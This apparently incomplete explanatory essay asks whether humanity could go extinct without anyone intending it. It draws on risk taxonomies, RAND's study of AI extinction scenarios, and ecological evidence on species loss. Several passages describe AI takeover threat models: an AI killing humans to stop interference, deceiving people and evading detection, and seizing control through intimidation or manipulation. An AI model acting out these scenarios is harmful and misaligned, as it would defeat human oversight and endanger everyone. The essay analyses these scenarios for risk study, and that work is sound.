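# Can Humanity Die Out Without Anyone Intending It? Unintended Causes of Extinction and the Record of Human Adaptability

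## What counts as extinction, and what counts as intent?

Human extinction is the death of every human being, whether sudden or gradual. Researchers have studied asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence as possible causes, and they disagree about whether any of these could kill everyone. Some hold that people are too numerous, scattered and adaptable to die out unless something sets out to kill them all, a position made explicit in a study by the American research institute RAND. Others point to the species that have already died out, almost none of which had an enemy that wanted to kill every member. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) cites an estimate that 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct.

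Writers on unintended extinction disagree partly because they use "extinction" and "intent" in several senses, and an argument that works for one sense can fail for another.

### Extinction and its neighbours

A disaster could kill 99.9999% of a world population of eight billion without causing extinction, because about 8,000 people would still be alive. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that a disaster which killed this percentage would still have to stop the survivors from recovering to cause extinction, though anything that deadly must have had a way of reaching nearly everybody. Their clearest example of extinction is an asteroid strike that fills the air with dust, so that crops fail for many years and humanity dies out.

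The definition includes long decline because a species that has too few children for long enough will die out, even if nobody dies violently. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, instead study "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, and set falling birth rates aside. The definition excludes the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* through evolution. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that our descendants might keep evolving until they counted as a different species, and that this would be no cause for concern in itself.

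A global catastrophe does severe damage worldwide but may leave many survivors. A volcanic eruption that dimmed the sun and cut harvests on every continent could be one. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual threshold as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within months to years. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls a 10% loss "global decimation" and defines global catastrophe as a 25% loss together with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. It describes these figures as partly arbitrary. A 25% loss would still leave some six billion people alive.

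Collapse is the rapid loss of a society's political order, economy or population, and its people may survive it. University College Cork's *What is societal collapse* proposes that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet its people's basic needs. It argues against the common definition, a breakdown of hierarchy, by citing the breakup of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century, which most people now think left the world better off. By either the paper's definition or the common one, a state can collapse completely while humanity remains far from extinction.

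The term "existential risk" causes the most confusion because it covers more than extinction. Bostrom coined the standard definition, a risk that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that took permanent control of the world and kept most future people in misery, which would qualify without killing off humanity. The U.S. Code, however, defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. A person's estimate of "existential risk" may therefore be much higher than their estimate of extinction, so a reader has to check which one they are giving.

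### From the first cause to the last survivor

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort extinction risks by how they get past three defences. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing to a global scale. Resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild after a global catastrophe. So each risk is labelled by its origin, how it scales up, and its "endgame", the way it reaches everybody.

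A risk is natural if people play no part in its origin, as with an asteroid. The other six classes differ in how many people it takes to trigger the catastrophe, and in what those people know and want.

| | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| They do not foresee the harm | Unseen | Latent |
| They foresee it but do not want it | Accident | Commons |
| They mean to do harm | Malicious | Conflict |

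The border between risks caused by few people and those caused by many lies somewhere around a hundred thousand to a million people, though most plausible risks fall well to one side of it. An unseen risk most likely comes with a new technology, such as a physics experiment whose danger nobody running it has spotted. A nuclear war started by a faulty warning system is an accident, because people knew that such a fault could happen. Terrorists who want to do damage on a huge scale pose a malicious risk. Asbestos is a small-scale example of a latent risk, since its use was widespread before anyone realised that it made people ill. In a commons risk, people know about the damage but cannot coordinate to stop it. Climate change went from latent to commons as knowledge of it spread, though the two categories still blur because nobody fully understands how the climate will react. Conflict risks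 cover wars and genocides.

How a risk scales up depends on how much damage it does before anyone can react and how large the steps are as it grows. An asteroid strike is large from the outset, so people have no chance to fight it while it is small. A leverage risk grows in one or a few big jumps, usually through a system that people built to concentrate power, such as nuclear command, which lets a few individuals start a war. A cascading risk, such as an epidemic, grows in many moderate steps, which normally gives people more chances to intervene unless it moves very fast, goes unrecognised for a long time or makes cooperation harder.

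To cause extinction, a catastrophe also has to reach everyone. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere people could be, like the effects of a gamma-ray burst, which is radiation from deep space that could strike the whole planet. A vector risk travels with people, as a disease does, and would have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples. In an agency risk, somebody deliberately tries to reach everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider a catastrophe that has none of these features and hits everyone by chance, but they dismiss it as too unlikely.

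Extinction can also happen indirectly, when some people survive the catastrophe but the species cannot last in the conditions it leaves. A habitat risk ruins the environment people depend on, as the asteroid's dust does. A capability risk removes something a society needs to survive in the long run, and it might take hundreds or thousands of years to cause extinction.

### Intent at the start and intent at the end

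Intent means aiming to kill everyone. A person, institution, species or machine that destroys others while pursuing something else is an indifferent agent, no matter how many die. An unintended cause may be a natural event, an accident, a side effect, or the combined result of many actions, none of which was meant to end humanity.

In a three-stage process, intent can be present at more than one stage. People may or may not mean harm at the start, and something may or may not be trying to kill every survivor at the end. Intent at one stage doesn't determine intent at the other. The five examples Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use to illustrate their scheme cover three of the four possible combinations.

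| | Nobody is trying to kill everyone at the end | An agent is trying to kill everyone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody means harm at the start | An asteroid strike causes an impact winter. A false alarm triggers a nuclear war, and a nuclear winter follows. | An AI learns rapidly in a way that nobody foresaw, then kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. |
| Someone means harm at the start | Terrorists release an engineered pandemic. A conventional proxy war escalates to nuclear war, and civilisation collapses for good. | None of the five. A group that began a massacre and then hunted down the survivors would belong here. |

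Nuclear winter is the cold and dark that smoke from burning cities might cause. The five were chosen to illustrate the paper's classes, so the empty cell is not evidence about likelihood.

The bottom row uses a broad definition of intent, since it includes any risk in which someone wishes to do harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that the people behind a malicious risk may not want extinction, and that in most wars the harm is only a means to something else. Under the strict definition of intent, the proxy war moves up to the same row as the asteroid, and the pandemic may too, depending on what the terrorists wanted.

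Critch and Tsimerman take the opposite approach. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also guilty of murdering bystanders killed in the attack, and they call an omnicide intentional if anyone intended to kill even part of the population. The proxy war is intentional by that rule. The false alarm arguably is too, since whoever launched the missiles meant to kill the people targeted, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify it as an accident. The rule is reasonable for assigning blame, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether humanity can die out without anyone intending it, because it would count a war in which both sides badly wanted to survive as intentional extinction.

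The line between accident and intent is not always clear. Bostrom points out that a state may find it useful to make its own weapons dangerously hard to control in order to frighten an opponent. If those weapons then go off by mistake, the accident is partly the result of a deliberate choice.

The AI example is awkward for a different reason. Like an indifferent agent, the machine has other final objectives, but killing everyone has become one of its aims along the way. That is enough for intent at the end, whatever the killing is for. Being pursued is what matters to the survivors, because an agent trying to make sure that nobody lives can anticipate their plans and respond to them, unlike a virus or a dust cloud.

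### Three defences and one product

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express the three defences as a formula:

p = c × g × e

The probability that a given risk causes human extinction within some period, say by 2100, is p. The probability that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe is c, the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global is g, and the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction is e.

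As a made-up example, suppose a certain kind of war has a 10% chance of breaking out, a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe if it does, and a 1% chance of then causing human extinction. Then p is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Now suppose a new technology has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but a 50% chance at each of the two later stages. Its p is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. Although the war is ten times as likely to start a disaster, the technology is more than twelve times as likely to end in extinction. If any of the three factors is zero, p is also zero.

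People who think extinction requires intent believe that e is close to zero unless some agent hunts down the survivors. If adding such an agent to the invented war raised e from 1% to 50%, the chance of extinction would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100, even though the war itself would be no more likely. To answer this view, one has to show that a ruined habitat, a lost capability or something that spreads by itself could also kill the survivors.

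The formula is limited because it treats each risk separately. Two catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither could alone, since each weakens the defences against the other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a precedent on a far smaller scale, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport caused planes to be diverted to another, where crowding made it impossible to keep taxiing planes off the take-off route. Two planes collided on the runway, an outcome nobody intended even though the attack that led to it was meant to cause harm.

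### Resilience and adaptability

Resilience is a population's capacity to withstand a shock and recover from it. It belongs to the third defence, and more of it means a lower e. Other writers also include adaptation. Jehn and colleagues count it as one of three parts of resilience, with robustness and recovery, and *Resilience*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), includes it in its definition.

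Adaptability is the capacity to change behaviour, diet, tools, location or institutions when conditions change. *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes resilience, a system's capacity to absorb disturbance and remain essentially the same system, from adaptability, the capacity of the people in the system to influence that resilience. One of its cases is a clear lake that takes in phosphorus from farmland. The lake's resilience is how much more phosphorus it can absorb before it turns murky with algae. Farmers show adaptability when they change how they use the land so that the lake can absorb more again. Earlier farmers had unintentionally reduced that capacity by spreading fertiliser.

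Adaptability helps with two of the three defences, response and resilience. In response, people who change their habits while a disaster is still growing can slow it down. Resilience includes survivors finding new foods or moving somewhere else afterwards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a society whose structure no longer lets it adapt as an example of a capability risk. Adaptability helps less with prevention, which has to happen before anything has gone wrong.

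## Why do some researchers think that killing everyone would take intent?

People live almost everywhere. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that some are out of touch with the rest of the world for months at a time, and others have several years' worth of food stored. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) call total extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters combined.

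### The last survivors

The argument for intent concerns the survivors of a disaster that has already killed most people. An unintended disaster will tend to miss some people, who may be on remote islands, in shelters or at sea. Once they realise what is happening, they can keep away from everyone else. Something would then have to find them, and on this view only an agent that wants everybody dead would have a reason to.

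Even very high death rates leave many survivors, whom anyone trying to kill everyone would still have to find. Each nine added to the share killed, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the number of survivors by ten.

| Share of eight billion people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a May 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, RAND physical scientist Michael Vermeer considers a disease that kills 99.99% of the people it infects. Even if everyone caught it, more than 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Far more might survive, because some people might never catch the disease. If it infected 99% of the world, another 80 million people would escape it.

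Probability theory gives the argument a more exact form. Suppose that each of the eight billion has the same small chance of surviving, s, and that one person's survival has no bearing on anyone else's. The probability that nobody survives is:

(1 − s)^8,000,000,000

If s is 1 in 10,000, the chance that nobody survives is effectively zero. If s is one in a billion, about eight people will survive on average, and the chance that nobody survives is still only about 1 in 3,000. Eight scattered people would probably not save the species, but the calculation shows how hard it is to kill everyone in a very large population by chance alone.

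But the last-survivors argument assumes that people's fates are independent. Suppose instead that a disaster has a 1% chance of stopping food production everywhere for so long that everyone starves, and a 99% chance of killing 99.99% of people at random. Each person's chance of surviving barely changes, from 0.01% to 0.0099%. But the chance of extinction rises from almost zero to 1%, and having more people in more places would not lower that risk. The argument is therefore strong for disasters that strike people separately, but much weaker for the loss of something they all need.

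Intent could also make the initial disaster worse. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher interviewed for Live Science's *What could drive humans to extinction?*, observes that natural selection produces dangerous diseases without any "direct 'intent'", whereas a person could try to design one to do as much harm as possible. Designing a disease this way doesn't by itself provide a means of killing the people it never reaches.

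### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, made the claim about intent explicit. Forecasters had often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%. The team doubted that such predictions helped policymakers much, and instead tried to work out how AI could cause extinction.

The researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". A single convincing scenario would refute it, but global catastrophes and collapses that left survivors did not count.

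The team examined nuclear war, disease and the deliberate heating of the planet. Vermeer's article summarises the results. A technology news report in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), quotes the study at length.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and scattered for an AI to target everyone, even if it could launch every warhead. Vermeer adds that the resulting fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

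Disease was harder to dismiss, and Vermeer calls it a plausible extinction threat. The study is more guarded, since the team could not determine whether disease was likely to cause extinction but could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them by other means.

The third scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer does not think ordinary climate change could kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The study calls this "a true extinction threat", although the team was unsure what AI would contribute to it.

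From the three scenarios the team drew four conditions that an AI would have to meet:

- It would need the objective of causing extinction.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough to succeed.
- It would have to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

The last condition is a serious obstacle to any AI that depends on human society. The Sociable reports that the team expected the infrastructure AI now relies on to almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, while there were still survivors to find. The team therefore considered intent far from sufficient and concluded that an AI lacking any of the four conditions would fail.

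They also thought intent was necessary. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". The study makes the same claim but limits it to the three scenarios examined.

### From a deliberate attempt to an accident

According to Vermeer, the team asked only whether an attempt by AI to kill everyone could succeed, not whether AI would make one. The answer can also help us judge the risk from accidents, because an attacker can do anything an accident could do, and can also choose the targets and follow up afterwards. If the best possible deliberate attempt to kill everyone with a certain weapon would fail, an accident with the same weapon should not kill everyone either.

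This reasoning works fairly well for nuclear war. If RAND is right that people would survive the launch of every existing warhead, they would also survive a war that began with a false alarm, at least in the short run. The reasoning does not apply to disease or global warming, because RAND's researchers thought that a deliberate attempt to cause extinction with either might succeed. Ruling out accidental extinction from these causes requires a separate reason to think that they could not kill everyone without anyone intending it.

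The separate reason for disease is that it would have to reach isolated communities. That reason doesn't apply to heating, because nobody would have to hunt for survivors on a planet with no habitable places left. According to the study, as quoted by The Sociable, heating on this scale could not happen unintentionally because it would require hiding the work from human observers. In other words, people would otherwise notice and stop it.

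That is a claim about politics, and it could be wrong, because commons risks persist even after people notice them. RAND's assumption seems reasonable to me for these gases, but only because there is no obvious commercial reason to make so much of them. The assumption would not apply to another harmful product that people had good reason to make and were slow to give up.

The first of the four conditions, the objective of causing extinction, follows partly from the team's choice to study deliberate extinction. It doesn't rule out extinction by accident. The team also looked at only three means, all of them familiar. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that technologies nobody has developed yet may plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of extinction, and the study provides very little evidence about those.

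The study itself describes a route to extinction that needs no intent. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, the team warns that a collapse and a drastic fall in population would leave people less able to withstand later natural catastrophes, so the risk of extinction could be high even while a viable population remained. Neither disaster would have to be deliberate. This also weakens the reassuring conclusion about nuclear war, which covers only what the war would do by itself.

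Vermeer also concedes in the article that someone might build an AI that met all four conditions, "perhaps even unintentionally". The machine would then intend extinction even though no human did. So even if Vermeer is right that someone or something has to want everybody dead, humanity could still die out because of a human mistake.

### Losing control first

In a reply published the following month, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Its main complaint was that RAND had measured the wrong thing, because those who take power by force seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Instead, they show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless.

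The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of a population of nine million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction, if it wanted to, by any method and over any length of time.

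If this is right, several of RAND's obstacles shrink. An AI that already ruled the world would have less need to hide, and could take as long as it liked to replace its human maintainers. But the Dutch example supports only the first step. People who surrender usually expect to live, and they would have much less reason to give in if they knew everyone would be killed. The AI in this reply also still has to want extinction, which is the part of RAND's position that matters most here. An AI that destroyed the human environment out of indifference would be a different case.

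JanJoar, a commenter on the reply, asked why it didn't begin with a counterexample, a strategy that RAND had overlooked. JanJoar thought that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that losing control to it would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. JanJoar also thought the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might cause extinction. Another commenter also wanted a concrete example. The answer to JanJoar was that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as has happened in many genocides. This describes a possible mechanism but doesn't explain how the last group would die.

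*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause extinction, holds that human dispersal and adaptability place a "substantial burden" on anyone arguing for extinction, since the collapse of civilisation does not imply it. Someone who says that AI is likely to kill everyone should be able to explain how the survivors would die. But a critic's failure to name an unintended route to extinction does not establish that extinction is impossible without intent, because that claim covers every possible route, including those nobody has thought of.

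RAND does not seem to have answered the Observatory directly, though its later work addressed loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Vermeer also co-wrote *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which describes an exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

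### Reaching everyone without looking for them

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept part of the last-survivors argument, because they also dismiss the idea that a disaster could reach everyone by chance. But they describe five routes to extinction, and only one of them, deliberate pursuit, requires an agent.

Spreading people across the Earth, even to remote islands, gives no protection against a ubiquity risk such as a gamma-ray burst. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest settling other planets as a defence.

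The last-survivors argument is strongest for the vector route. A disease would have to spread everywhere before people knew to hide from it. Submarine crews, existing shelters and isolated peoples already offer so much protection that the researcher Nick Beckstead has argued more shelters would add only a little. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, although they think one could contribute.

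With a habitat risk, people who hide in a shelter eventually run out of food, and if nothing will grow outside, they can die without anyone hunting them down. The change can also be less violent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include an environmental change that reduces the average number of viable offspring below replacement level. Adaptability could still save people by giving them another source of food or a way to restore their fertility, but being scattered would not help if the change were worldwide.

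A capability risk can begin with a disaster that leaves many survivors. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' example of the proxy war, the survivors die in a later catastrophe that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, makes a similar point in Live Science. He thinks that nuclear war alone is unlikely to cause extinction, but that a catastrophe killing only part of humanity could bring conflict and insecurity, weaken resilience to other threats and start a more gradual decline.

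Even deliberate pursuit does not always involve a wish to kill. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that someone might try to reach every person on Earth for another reason and kill them all by accident. For example, a hypothetical medical programme might seek out everyone, including the most isolated peoples, to give them a treatment that turned out years later to be fatal.

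## How do species die out when nothing is trying to kill them?

Many species die out because their surroundings change faster than they can adapt. The climate may shift, a competitor may take their food, or they may meet a predator or disease their ancestors never faced. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) also lists evolutionary arms races, in which a species fails to keep pace with its enemies. Mass extinctions are much rarer and can be far more abrupt. More than 75% of species disappeared in each of the five largest, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins.

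Each of these causes has killed the last members of some species, even though nothing was pursuing the survivors in order to wipe the species out. Past extinctions are therefore useful evidence about how an unintended cause can affect everyone.

### How often species die out

Biologists usually give the background extinction rate in extinctions per million species-years. At a rate of 1, a group of a million species would lose one species a year on average. The mammal estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected range from 1.8, based on fossils, to 0.023, based on the DNA of living species. The table applies three of these estimates to the roughly 5,700 mammal species alive today.

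| Estimate | Extinctions per million species-years | Average lifetime of a species | Expected mammal extinctions, 1500 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fossil estimate | 1.8 | 560,000 years | 5 |
| Fossils from the past 66 million years | 0.4 | 2.5 million years | 1 |
| DNA of living species | 0.023 | 43 million years | 0.07 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of almost 80, partly because they measure different things. Palaeontologists recognise a fossil species by its shape. If a lineage changes until they give it a new name, the old species counts as extinct, even though no population died out. The same is true if a species splits into two new ones. Molecular estimates use family trees of living species and count an extinction only when a whole branch ends. Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation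 and extinction rate estimates*, express the relationship as a sum:

fossil extinction rate = rate at which branches end + rate at which species split into two new ones + rate at which species change into a successor

If these three rates were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per million species-years, the fossil rate would be 0.6, six times the molecular rate, and both would be correct. When Silvestro and colleagues compared fossils with family trees for nine groups of organisms, the two estimates initially agreed for only three groups. After the team allowed for splitting and gradual change, the estimates were compatible for eight.

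Both methods have weaknesses. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), whose paper *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* is the source of the 0.023 figure, note that fossil data are coarse and come mostly from sea creatures with hard parts. Family trees of living species contain little direct evidence of extinct branches, and they sometimes imply that almost nothing went extinct, which the fossils contradict. De Vos and colleagues settle on a typical rate of about 0.1 across plants and animals.

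The highest fossil figure is probably too high for a comparison with human extinction, because humans who evolved into another species would not have died out in the sense that matters here. But even that figure implies only about five mammal extinctions since 1500, and there have been at least 80.

### Extinctions that people caused without meaning to

Most of the difference is due to people. Our own species is the closest precedent for an indifferent agent.

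The pattern began long before 1500. Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, studied the 351 mammal species known to have died out in the past 126,000 years. A model based only on the size of the human population reproduced the losses with 96% accuracy. A model based on global temperature was 64% accurate, little better than the 59% of a model that assumed a constant extinction rate. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because human numbers and total extinctions both grew over the period, and any two growing quantities tend to match. Geography is better evidence, since extinction rates rose in North America and Madagascar around the time people arrived, whereas the best-supported model for Africa, where mammals had evolved alongside human hunters, has no rise.

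Birds have the best record of recent extinctions. Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012), in *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, found that introduced species had contributed to 58% of bird species extinctions since 1500 and hunting to 52%, with many species affected by both. Introduced animals did most of their damage through predation, which contributed to the loss of 117 species and subspecies, while competition contributed to the loss of only six. The team knew of no bird species wiped out by a natural catastrophe in that time, and of only one subspecies, a wren on a volcanic island.

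The brown treesnake of Guam shows how few animals it takes to start such an extinction. The snake reached this Pacific island by accident shortly after the Second World War. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* estimates that the population began with ten snakes or fewer, possibly with one pregnant female. By the 1980s their descendants lived in every land habitat on the island, and *Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals* reports densities of more than 50 snakes per hectare. The native insect-eating birds had by then vanished from almost all of Guam. According to *‘Natural experiment’ Demonstrates Top-Down Control of Spiders by Birds*, only some starlings on an air base and some swiftlets in three caves remained, while the nearby islands of Saipan and Tinian kept relatively healthy bird populations. Szabo and colleagues blame the snake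 for the complete extinction of one species and three subspecies.

Guam's treesnake eats rodents as well as forest birds, so it could stay common while the birds disappeared. If it had eaten only forest birds, it would have gone hungry as they grew scarce, and a few birds might have survived.

Disease probably wiped out the two native rat species of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean. Both were abundant in 1887. Black rats arrived in 1899, probably aboard the steamship *Hindustan*. People soon saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths, and by 1908 both species were apparently extinct. A parasitologist who visited at the time suspected a blood parasite carried by the black rats' fleas. *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean)* (Wyatt, Campos and colleagues, 2008) reports testing 21 museum specimens for the parasite. Its DNA was found in six, including both black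 and native rats, but not in any of the three specimens collected before the black rats came.

Disease is the best explanation for the extinctions, but it isn't certain. Three uninfected specimens is a small sample, and all three belonged to one native species, while the infected native rats belonged to the other. Nobody can now test whether the parasite would have killed either species. The black rats might instead have eaten the native rats or taken their food, although Wyatt and colleagues point out that black rats live alongside another species of rat on eight of the Marshall Islands. The island's native shrew, which the parasite probably could not infect, survived until at least 1985.

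The largest case is the chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of amphibians and often kills them. It probably came from Asia, and *Major Emerging Fungal Diseases of Reptiles and Amphibians* attributes its worldwide spread mainly to the trade in wild animals, especially African clawed frogs and bullfrogs. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, conclude that the fungus contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, about 6.5% of known amphibian species. Ninety of these are confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers.

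The declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not identify the fungus until 1998. *Witnessing extinction in real time*, a biologist's first-hand account, describes returning to a protected forest in Central America in December 1996. The weather was perfect for frogs and the habitat was intact, but frogs were dying in the researchers' hands and nobody knew why.

Much of the evidence is indirect because so many declines came before the discovery. In *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011) found that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14% of the species officially listed as at risk from it. Scheele and colleagues therefore also relied on the pattern of each decline and on expert opinion. Their total of 501 could be too high or too low, but the sudden mass deaths in undisturbed places are hard to explain without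 a disease.

### Hunters and the species they hunt

Hunting is different because hunters intend to kill. But they want meat, feathers or pets, and someone who wants more of these next year has a reason to keep the species alive. Szabo and colleagues mention pigeons that people killed for food, parrots that they caught for sale and Hawaiian songbirds whose red and yellow feathers decorated royalty. People didn't need to wipe out a species for any of these uses, which ended once the species was gone.

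Like the treesnake, hunters can still drive a species to extinction because they have other food. When one kind of bird becomes rare, they can live on other animals or crops, and they may go on killing the last few birds whenever they come across them. A hunter who spares a bird may also just leave it for somebody else, which is a small version of a commons risk.

People sometimes do try to kill every member of a population. Conservationists have tried to rid islands of rats, cats and other introduced mammals more than 1,200 times, and *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* reports an average success rate of 85%. Intent clearly helps, since these teams can keep looking until they find the last animal. But they still fail about one time in seven, even though the animals are confined to islands and cannot understand what the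 teams are trying to do.

### Why disease seldom finishes a species alone

Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the species extinctions known to have occurred between 1500 and 2008, according to *The role of infectious diseases in biological conservation* (Smith, Acevedo-Whitehouse and Pedersen, 2009), which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite for this figure. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) gives the count as 31 of 833 plant and animal extinctions.

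The true share is probably higher, because extinct species leave few bodies to examine. The Christmas Island specimens are a rare exception. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, also conclude that biologists may have underestimated the role of disease. But the share should still be fairly low, because many diseases spread more slowly as their hosts become scarce and infected animals meet fewer others. Below a certain density, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the disease dies out before the host does.

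McCallum and colleagues describe three ways around this obstacle:

- **Another host or a refuge outside the body.** The disease may live in a species that tolerates it and go on infecting the vulnerable one. Tadpoles and hardier frogs do this for the chytrid fungus, which also spreads through water.
- **Contact that does not depend on density.** Animals seek out mates even when there are few of them, so a sexually transmitted disease can keep spreading in a sparse population. Insects that carry a disease can have a similar effect.
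- **A very small population.** A few chance deaths can then finish the host before the disease fades.

New diseases are especially dangerous because the host has not yet evolved defences. In Hawaii, at least 12 species of land birds disappeared around the start of the twentieth century, when avian malaria first appeared there. Several surviving species now live only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for mosquitoes to spread the disease.

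A microbe that a species usually carries without harm can also become deadly when conditions change. Central Asia's saiga antelopes carry one such bacterium, which in hot and humid weather has killed up to 60% of the species at once. The saiga survived, as most species do after a severe epidemic. Disease usually drives a species extinct only in combination with another cause, and either may come first. Other pressures had already wiped out the Polynesian land snail *Partula turgida* in the wild when an infection killed the last captive snails at London Zoo.

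Introduced species also usually contribute to extinctions alongside other causes. *Invasive alien species affect protected areas and most natural ecosystems*, a summary from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, reports that introduced species were a factor in 60% of recorded extinctions and the only driver in 16%.

### How decline feeds on itself

A population that has become small can die out even after the original threat has gone. The simplest explanation is bad luck, and a birth-death model shows how much luck matters. Suppose that each individual gives birth at a rate b and dies at a rate d, regardless of what happens to the others. Let q be the chance that one individual's line of descendants eventually dies out. If the individual dies before reproducing, which has a probability of d/(b + d), the line ends at once. Otherwise there is a birth, and two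 lines have to die out instead of one. So:

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

When births exceed deaths, the solution is q = d/b. For a population of N individuals to go extinct, all N lines have to fail, so the probability of extinction is:

(d/b)^N

The table shows the result for b = 1.05 and d = 1, which means that births exceed deaths by 5%.

| Starting population | Probability of eventual extinction |
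|---|---|
| 10 | 61% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | Less than one in a billion billion |

A growing population of ten is therefore more likely to die out than not, while one of 1,000 will almost certainly survive. But if the birth rate were twice the death rate, a population founded by ten would die out only about once in a thousand times. A birth rate that high may be how Guam's snakes survived their first years.

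Real populations are less safe than this because their members share the same droughts and epidemics, so their deaths are not independent. Birth and death rates also tend to get worse as numbers fall, which makes further decline more likely. Relatives breed with each other, so more of their young inherit two copies of a harmful gene. The loss of genetic variety can also make a population more prone to disease, as McCallum and colleagues note for bighorn sheep and hawks. Some animals never find a mate, and if only five are left, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all are the same sex. If such problems cut b from 1.05 to 1.01, the extinction risk for a population of ten rises from 61% to 91%.

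These losses can take a long time to happen. When people clear most of a forest, the remaining patches may keep all their species for decades, although some populations are already too small to last. Ecologists call the losses still to come an extinction debt. A count of survivors soon after a disaster may therefore understate the risk of extinction.

If deaths exceed births, however, q is 1, and a population of any size is certain to die out unless the rates change. Having more individuals delays extinction, but not by much, because a population shrinking at a steady rate takes the same time to halve whatever its size. A thousand people would dwindle to one after about ten halvings, and eight billion after about 33, so a population eight million times as large would take only a little over three times as long.

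For a species to die out, deaths have to exceed births everywhere it lives. If births keep up with deaths in even one place, as in the Hawaiian mountains, the species can survive there. A large population therefore protects a species very well against bad luck but poorly against a lasting change that affects the whole world.

### Which species survive

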